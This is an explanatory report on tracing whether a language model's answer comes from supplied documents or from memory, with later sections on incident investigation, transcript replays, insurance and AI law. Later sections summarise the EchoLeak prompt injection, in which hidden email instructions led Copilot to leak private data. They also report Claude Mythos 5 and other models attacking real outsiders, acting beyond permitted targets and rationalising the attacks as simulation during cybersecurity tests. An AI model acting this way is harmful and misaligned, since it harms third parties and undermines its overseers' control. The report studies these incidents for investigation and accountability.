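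In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a page of documentation correctly states that the command `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. The page supports the model's answer, but it may score as low as an irrelevant page if the model had already learned the command. They distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it contains, and removing the passage takes away only the text.

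Neither a retrieval log nor a stored prompt shows what the model already knew, because both list only what it received. The insurer can check whether the model knows the rule by asking the fence question without any documents, which costs a fraction of a cent. But even a model that knows the rule may take its answer from the clause when given the documents.

The insurer mostly needs to know whether the answer would change if the clause did. A removal test doesn't show this, because a model with no clause can draw only on its training, while a changed clause may conflict with that training. Engineers can test directly which one the answer follows by editing the clause.

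### Changing a value instead of removing it

*Cited but Unused* measured how often models keep to what they remember when the passages contradict it. The test, called value substitution, works as follows:

1. A model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software finds a number or date that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
3. It replaces that value everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
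4. The model answers again from the edited passages.
5. If the new answer contains the false value, the claim came from the passages. If it contains the original value, the claim came from memory.

For example, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967". That answer is false but faithful to the passages. When the passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, the same model correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037, but cited two passages that no longer contained that year.

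The main experiment used 800 questions with five passages each and six small open models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

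Larger Qwen models tended to have higher rates, although the differences between the three largest are uncertain. Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so a model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model reported the false value but also gave the true one and objected that the source looked wrong. When told that the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, it repeated the date and added that "this could be an error in the provided information". The researchers counted these answers as following the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

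The test covers only claims with a number that the software can edit, and it discards the 19% to 24% of records in which the new answer contains neither value. Three people judged 120 of the 14B model's answers without seeing the labels, and their majority vote matched the labels 83% of the time. That is good enough to trust the rough size of the rates, but not small differences between models.

### How the edit affects the rate

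An early version of the test replaced values in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage about 2029 could therefore still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that read 2016 in the title seemed to have remembered it. Human review exposed the mistake, which caused 15 of the reviewers' 18 disagreements with the labels. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

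This mistake would be much easier to make with a long prompt. To edit every mention of the 21-day deadline, including any that say "three weeks", an engineer has to check five passages under design A and 7,500 under design B. The test would count an answer taken from a missed copy as memory, so missed copies would make long prompts look worse in a comparison than they are.

Larger date changes also made the models keep to their memory more often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 4.6% of the time when dates moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for the usual shift of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. For the 14B model, the rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the smallest edits are probably the best guide to ordinary use. The rate was also higher with four worked examples in the prompt (12.6%) than with none (5.4%).

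Newer models follow text that contradicts their training more often than the trend among the Qwen models might suggest. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and famous facts were harder to override than obscure ones. An assistant that has already told the claims handler "no" may therefore be less likely to accept an amendment it opens later in the same session.

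Value substitution also misses cases where memory influences an answer without supplying the remembered value. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles and replaced all the names, dates and numbers with consistent invented ones. All nine models became less accurate on questions that required reasoning about the changed details. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to those reasoning questions repeated the real fact. Familiar material evidently helps a model reason, even when the model doesn't copy an answer from memory.

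### Why checking support doesn't reveal the origin

Readers can't spot claims from memory by looking for missing citations. In *Cited but Unused*, the four models with 3 billion parameters or more cited a source for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory and 93% to 98% of their claims from the passages.

The researchers also tried entailment checkers, models that estimate whether one text supports another. They scored each checker by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The main checker averaged 0.51 across the six models, and three others did little better.

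The paper attributes this to a model answering from memory and picking a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check succeeds. That is a good reason to expect checkers to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edits had removed the original value from every passage. A perfect checker would have rejected every claim from memory, but these checkers apparently miss changed dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the checker gave claims from memory more support on average (0.33) than claims that matched the edited text (0.21).

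A better checker would solve that problem, but it still wouldn't show where the fence answer came from. The storm exclusion supports the "no" whether the model read it in the prompt or remembered it from training.

### Comparing the model with and without the passages

A more promising signal is how much the passages change the model's prediction at the exact point where the disputed value appears. For a value *v*, the change in log-probability is

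$$\Delta(v)=\ln p(v\mid C,Q)-\ln p(v\mid Q)$$

where *C* is the supplied text and *Q* is the question, along with any part of the answer that comes before *v*. If the model already knows the value, it is likely even without the passages, and the change is small. The researchers also measured the change in entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token.

The researchers compared ten methods on the same claims. Comparisons at the disputed token averaged an AUROC of 0.79, and similar comparisons over a whole sentence averaged about 0.67 to 0.70. Methods that score whole passages by their effect on the answer averaged 0.59 to 0.67. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. Removing a passage lowers the support for a value, but doesn't force the model to choose between that value and another.

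The 0.79 is optimistic, because the researchers knew which number in the answer to test. When they had to search all the numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

A more basic problem is that the signal detects what the model can produce from memory, not what it used. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the disputed value for 220 claims. When given the edited passage, it answered from memory on 29 of these (13.2%), compared with 2.9% of the claims whose value it couldn't produce. On the other 191, it followed the edited passage even though it could produce the true value without it. For the insurer, this means the "no" might well change if the clause were changed, even though removing the clause has no effect.

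Running both tests tells the insurer more than either one does:

| Without documents | After editing every copy of the clause | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Answer changes | The model knows the rule but follows the clause |
| "No" | Still "no" | Memory outweighs the clause, or a copy remains |
| Doesn't know | Answer changes | The answer depends on the documents |
| Doesn't know | Still "no" | A copy probably remains in the prompt |

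Even the first row doesn't show whether the original "no" came from the clause or from the model's memory. When the two agree, the model gives the same answer from either source, and the edit shows only what the model does when they disagree.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when few claims come from memory. Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 claims, of which 80 come from memory. A detector that catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 25% of the rest, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.79 allows, would produce these results:

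| | From memory | From the documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 230 | 286 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 690 | 714 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 286 flags are right, or about one in five. In general, if a share $\pi$ of claims comes from memory, and the detector catches a share *t* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of correct flags is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

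With the same *t* and *f*, precision would be about 3% at the study's lowest rate (1.2%) and 34% at its highest (15.7%). For half its flags to be correct at a rate of 8%, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 25% to about 6%.

If missing a claim from memory is *c* times as harmful as a false alarm, *Cited but Unused* shows that flagging is worthwhile only when precision exceeds $1/(1+c)$. For flags with 20% precision, *c* would have to be more than about 4.1. The study's own detector never exceeded 0.45 precision, so if both errors were equally harmful, it would have done more harm than good on all six models.

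The insurer could use the flags to choose which claims to test by editing the documents. Under design A, testing all 1,000 claims would cost about $5 for input, so the insurer hardly needs a detector. Under design B, the same tests would cost about $8,000 before caching. Testing only the 286 flagged claims would reduce that to about $2,300, but the insurer would miss 24 of the 80 claims that came from the model's memory.

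### Putting the knowledge into the weights

Researchers usually don't know exactly what a model learned in training. To deal with this, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, training them further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, and compared them with the originals. Without any documents in the prompt, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3.

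For each of 1,987 questions, the prompt then contained three passages from the training documents and three from documents the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning. Four attribution methods ranked the six passages by influence, once for the original model and once for the fine-tuned one. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM remove text, while TokenShapley compares the model's internal states.

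The researchers measured the agreement between the two rankings with a score that gives most weight to the top places:

$$\text{agreement}=\sum_{d\geq 1}\frac{1}{2^{d}}\cdot\frac{\text{passages shared by both top-}d\text{ lists}}{d}$$

Identical rankings score about 1, and two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3. The actual scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, so the rankings before and after fine-tuning had little in common. The influence scores from the three removal methods also shifted lower, as one would expect if the model needed the passages less.

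Trinh and colleagues regard the low agreement as a failure because they think a passage that supports a correct answer should keep its rank even if the model also knows the fact. But removal tests define influence as how much removing a passage changes the answer, and by that definition the passage should score lower once the model knows the fact. Fine-tuning may also have altered the models in other ways. Training another copy on unrelated text would have shown how much the rankings change even when the model isn't taught the facts.

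In a further test, the methods had to identify which passages came from the model's training documents. The researchers converted influence scores into labels by assuming that the model already knew a relevant passage if it had little effect. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would give 50%. None of the methods was designed for this task, and a passage can also have little effect because it is unhelpful. The correct labels record which documents the model had trained on, not which knowledge it used to answer. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a low influence score as a sign that the answer came from memory.

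### Looking inside the model, or asking it

A model's internal states may separate the prompt's influence from what the model already knew better than influence scores do. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some examples asked for a name that the model knew but the prompt omitted, and others asked for a name that the prompt contained but the model didn't know. The best classifiers told the two kinds of example apart with scores of up to 0.96 out of 1.

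These examples leave out the insurer's case, where both sources have the answer. On such questions, the classifier attributed 87% of the answers to the prompt, but nobody knows how many of those labels were right. The classifier's score also fell to 0.72 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer. Each model needs its own classifier, and an insurer that uses a closed model can't train one.

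The insurer could also ask the model whether a document changed its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-report on eleven leading models, using suggestions from users. The researchers removed each suggestion and sampled four new answers to see whether it had changed the original one. The models' reports had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. When a suggestion had changed the answer, most models rarely reported it.

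Training on the results of such removals raised the balanced accuracy of four smaller open models to between 0.85 and 0.90 on the main test. In 48 of 50 examined cases where a trained model wrongly credited a source, it would have given the same answer without that source. The training may make models better at predicting the result of a removal, but it can't show which source they used when both sources agree, because its labels also come from removals.

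### Whether longer prompts change the balance

*Cited but Unused* found that the number of retrieved passages made no significant difference to Qwen2.5-7B's rate of claims from memory, which was 9.1% with one passage, 9.3% with three, 8.2% with five and 7.7% with ten. This suggests that an insurer using design A needn't worry much about whether it retrieves five passages or ten. But the experiment used one small model and could easily have missed a difference of 3 percentage points.

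It is very weak evidence about design B, because its prompt has 750 times as many passages as the longest prompt tested. The ten passages were also the search's best matches for the question, while most of the insurer's archive has nothing to do with fences.

*Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of irrelevant text more directly. The researchers gave two small models a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training, then added more and more unrelated text. As the prompts grew, the models increasingly answered from memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the passage contradicted the model's memory than when it agreed. Both models are old by now, with context windows of only 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

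Adding relevant text may have the opposite effect. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studied models that received up to 100 retrieved passages. In their most accurate settings, the models relied mostly on the passages, and the quality of the search strongly affected whether they used the passages or their memory. If both results hold for current models, the insurer's assistant would be more likely to rely on memory when a single amendment contradicts what it learned in training than when dozens of documents repeat the new rule.

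## Investigating an incident and meeting duties to keep records

Suppose a claims handler, relying on the assistant, tells a customer that she has 30 days to report storm damage. She reports it on day 25, and the insurer rejects her claim because the deadline is 21 days. The policy in the archive gives the correct deadline, but an outdated claims guide there still lists 30 days. To find out whether the old guide caused the answer, an investigator can use only the records the insurer kept.

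### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where an incident usually has a chain of causes. Some causes lie in the system (its training, standing instructions and the software around the model), and others lie in the context, such as an unclear request or a misleading document. The final cause is often what they call a cognitive error, a visible failure to notice, understand or act properly on the input. The term describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person. In the deadline case, the model may have relied on the wrong document, the archive contained an outdated guide, and the insurer's software had no check for superseded texts. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

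To find out which causes apply, an investigator needs three groups of records:

- Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. They include the standing instructions, the user's question, outside text, any written reasoning, the answer and the times.
- System documentation and access cover the model's version and settings, a history of changes, and sometimes access to the model itself.
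- Tool information covers each tool's version, what it could do, its state before and after use, and any errors.

Ezell and colleagues divide these groups into 18 items, and outside text is only one of them. Two incidents from 2025 show why the others matter. In April, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the company suspected was due to a combination of changes to its training. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its standing instructions. A complete list of the documents given to each model would not have explained either case, although a stored copy of Grok's full prompt would have shown the new instruction.

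The insurer's two designs supply these records unequally:

| Record | Design A (retrieval) | Design B (long context) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Five passages, if the log keeps their words | The whole archive, if the insurer keeps each version |
| Logs of other software | Query, ranks, scores and filters | Little, because there is no search |
| Tool information | Version, index and errors of the search tool | None for a single prompt |
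| Instructions, question, answer and reasoning | Only if the insurer saves them | Only if the insurer saves them |
| Model version and settings | Only if the insurer saves them | Only if the insurer saves them |
| History of changes | Model, instructions, archive, index and embedding model | Model, instructions and archive |

Design B has fewer parts, so its operator has fewer records to keep and fewer that could be lost. Design A's extra records describe a search that could itself have gone wrong, and the investigator can also use them to find out whether the old guide reached the model at all. Under design B, the guide is in every prompt, so the investigator learns nothing about this particular answer from finding it there.

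In 2025, researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could lead Copilot to reveal private information. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices left out details that would explain why the model complied. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any reasoning, as well as documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. An audit log entry that only names the email would not be enough.

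They recommend that companies store complete logs by default for an initial period and keep them longer when an incident needs investigation. Public incident reports can contain redacted versions of the logs. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. The insurer therefore needs its own copies to deal with late complaints.

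### Where records and reports fall short

A complaint is often the first sign of a problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned of an incident in its own tests because its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the deadline case, a monitor would have nothing unusual to detect, because the answer is polite, plausible and backed by a real document.

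Sidhu and colleagues find no standard for what companies should monitor or report, and no widely adopted system for recording near misses. If a handler notices the 30-day error before it reaches a customer, the insurer may fix that one reply and keep no record that the assistant makes this mistake. They reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers, and only about half described a dedicated process for investigating and responding to incidents. The developers may do more than they publish.

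Two of the gaps affect the record of sources. The company that deploys a model may not be able to monitor everything users put in its context window, and the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing well enough for an investigation. If a handler pastes an old email into the conversation, that source would appear only in the full prompt, not in the retrieval log or the archive.

To close such gaps, Sidhu and colleagues propose that operators record each run's inputs, outputs, model version, settings and other details in a form that makes tampering detectable. They also want operators to collect as little personal data as possible, and acknowledge that the two aims conflict. Retrieval eases the conflict somewhat, because a log of five passages exposes less about other people than a million-token prompt full of case files.

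Their proposed form for initial and follow-up reports has fields for the model's name and version, how people were using it, who was harmed and what may have contributed. Reporters can tick a box for "data issue". The form has no field for the text the model received, so a company could complete it without mentioning the old guide.

### Replay as a procedure

Complete records show that the old guide was in the prompt. To test whether it influenced the answer, the investigator can replay the case:

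1. Preserve the exact prompt, including the standing instructions and the order of the documents, along with the model version and settings. One important setting is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.
2. Run the unchanged prompt many times and count how often the wrong answer appears.
3. Change one text. The investigator can delete the old guide, correct its figure, or replace it with a neutral text of the same length so that everything else stays in place.
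4. Run the edited prompt the same number of times.
5. Compare the two rates and calculate the uncertainty.

The second step matters because a model that misbehaved once may not do so again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. At that rate, a single replay would look normal about four times in five, and ten replays would all look normal about one time in ten.

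Suppose the assistant says "30 days" in 18 of 50 runs with the old guide in the prompt and in 3 of 50 without it. The rates are 36% and 6%, a difference of 30 percentage points. With $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the two rates and *n* for the number of runs in each group, an approximate 95% interval is

$$(p_1-p_0)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

which gives 30 ± 15, or about 15 to 45 points. The interval is wide, but it excludes zero comfortably. The guide clearly makes the error more common.

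The customer's lawyer will ask whether the guide caused the one answer the customer received. Without the guide, the model would probably still say "30 days" about three times in 50, perhaps because other insurers use that deadline. If the measured rates are right, at least 15 of every 18 wrong answers would not have occurred without the guide. The guide therefore probably caused the customer's wrong answer, and the chance that the model would have made the mistake anyway is at most about one in six.

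Detecting a smaller effect would take many more runs. To measure a difference between rates of 36% and 31% to within 5 points, the investigator would need about 700 runs of each prompt. The investigator should also be careful about testing many passages and reporting the one that appears responsible, because with a 5% false-alarm rate, testing all 7,500 passages under design B would wrongly flag about 375. An automated tracing tool can narrow the list first, but the investigator should then confirm any suspected passage with fresh runs.

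Cost is no longer much of an obstacle once there is a suspect. Input for the 100 runs in the example costs about 50 cents under design A and about $36, with caching, under design B. Access to the old model could be a bigger problem. If the provider has withdrawn the version that gave the answer, a replay on its successor shows only what the successor would do.

Agents are harder to replay. The investigator has to choose a point in the session to restart from, and the saved tool results are usable only while the model repeats its original steps. Once the model searches for something else, the investigator needs a live or simulated tool.

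### Edited replays of real incidents

Anthropic and AISI both ran replays of this kind in 2026, after Claude models acted against real outsiders during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers tests whose instructions wrongly said the models had no internet access. The researchers took the saved transcripts, edited a few lines, restarted the model from that point and had another model judge what it did next. They mainly wanted to know whether the models would have stopped with clearer evidence that their targets were real.

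| Model | Change to the transcript | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs of a real system, such as genuine certificates | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but acted outside the test environment about as often, near 45% |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
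| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if three turns came in between |
| Internal research model | A fictional company's name in place of the real one | It backed off in none of the runs, compared with 5.5% before the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead much less often |

(The first row gives the results from the later of the two points at which Anthropic made this edit.)

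These replays show that an operator can measure the influence of a single line in agent sessions that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5's session contained almost 1,900 actions. The certificates changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings but not what it did, so an auditor who relied on its written reasoning would have overestimated their influence. Visible reasoning is also weaker evidence than it was, because Anthropic first accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation and later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards saying so.

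The most useful result for anyone auditing long prompts is that the same reminder had more than twice the effect when it came last in the context. An investigator who moves a document while editing the prompt may therefore measure the effect of its position instead of its content. Compaction can cause a similar error. When the researchers paused Mythos 5's session and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers acknowledging that they might rose from near zero before the second compaction to about 40% just after it. An investigator who replays a late step from the full history, instead of the shortened context the model had, may therefore get a different result.

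The result for the research model needs many runs to support it. If a model backs off 5.5% of the time, 50 runs will contain no such case about 6% of the time by chance. Two other edits make the result more convincing. The model backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. But those edits inserted statements into the model's own reasoning, so they don't show how often a document would have led it to the same conclusion.

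Anthropic could run these tests because it had both the models and the transcripts. But an operator also has to be able to find the right records. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained a fourth incident. A later search covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review.

AISI built simulated versions of its own test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), adds that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The technical report also describes similar results in models from other companies.

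This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the person was real. It doesn't identify a text that caused the attacks. To do that, AISI would have to find an edit that reliably changed the attack rate, as Anthropic did by stating outright that the host was live.

### What the edits could not settle

These replays can't establish whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. Its answers depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Anthropic also examined the model's internal state and found weak signs of unexpressed doubts, but the tools Anthropic used can produce false explanations.

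Models' suspicion that they are being tested also complicates comparisons between them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might behave better in a real system, or they might convince themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Similarly, newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replays but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

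Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible for deciding whether a model is safe to use. It doesn't help an investigator find out what caused a particular action, because the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation may be one of the causes.

Anthropic also notes that its added lines and simulated tool results couldn't perfectly reproduce the original surroundings, and that the replays started partway through a session, so some of the bad behaviour may have continued what the model had already been doing. Comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more reliable than any single rate, because the model that judged the results made the same kinds of mistakes in both.

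Most of these problems would be much smaller for the insurer. Its assistant answers a single prompt, so an unchanged replay gives the model exactly the same tokens as the original run, and the model cannot tell that it is a replay. Correcting one figure in an old guide is unlikely to reveal the replay either. The insurer would face Anthropic's difficulties only if it used an agent that worked through many searches and documents before answering.

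### What a liability insurer might ask for

The insurer may have its own insurance against mistakes by its assistant. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend what that second insurer should expect after a claim. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several co-authors work in insurance, so they have a commercial interest in such cover. They say that technical investigation of AI failures is still at an early stage.

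They want insurance cover to depend on records such as version histories, tool calls, the origin of data, and the system's inputs and outputs. Without these, the claims assessor has little more than the customer's account of what happened. They also suggest making a structured forensic report a condition for settling major claims.

The origin of an error could decide who pays for it. Trout and colleagues discuss a policy that excludes losses caused by the underlying model, because one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of companies at once. To apply the exclusion, an assessor has to separate the model's faults from those of the software and data around it. The assessor may need to rerun the prompt on the model alone, check any data the company used for further training, review calls to the retrieval system, and look for standing instructions that put undue pressure on the model.

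In the deadline case, the assessor could quickly trace the error using the retrieval log. If the five passages included the policy's 21-day deadline and nothing about 30 days, the error came from the model and the exclusion applies. If they included the old guide, the insurer's archive contributed and the loss may be covered. Under design B, the prompt always includes both documents, so the assessor would need a replay to tell whether the archive contributed. With the rates in the example, the replay would indicate that it did.

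Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify this much work, but they want the records to be available for those that are. They also point out that an agent may have read an outside web page that has since changed or disappeared. Neither a copy of the archive nor an old index would contain that page, so the operator has to save its text when the agent reads it.

Liability can also discourage companies from investigating. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. A replay carries the same risk for the insurer, because a 30-point difference would show a court that the outdated guide probably caused the customer's loss.

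### What the law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, an incident is serious if an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
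- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline under Article 73 is 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other incidents. Near misses don't count. A rejected claim for storm damage probably wouldn't count either, because the assistant didn't damage the property. In that case, the insurer would have no duty under Article 73 to explain the 30-day answer to anyone.

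When an incident does qualify, the European Commission's draft report template has questions about what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, while the definitive cause goes in a final report. A company could answer by naming a document that misled the model, and a replay would make that answer much stronger. But these questions don't require a list of everything the model received, or a test of whether any of it changed the output.

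The draft rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models came closer to covering influence. Under the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, developers would report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse its root causes. The qualification is reasonable, but it would let a developer with poor records submit a thinner report. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

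The Act covers automatic logging and the retention of logs separately, in Articles 12, 19 and 26. Its special logging rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, requires logs to record the source used, the reference database, among other things. The insurer's equivalent would be a note of which version of the archive the assistant used, and either design can supply one. The note would show that the old guide was available, but not that it produced the answer.

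California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition, which New York has also adopted, includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. To apply that rule, a developer has to judge whether the model was being deceptive. Anthropic could not establish this for Mythos 5's statements about the simulation, even with the full transcript, the model's internal state and repeated replays.
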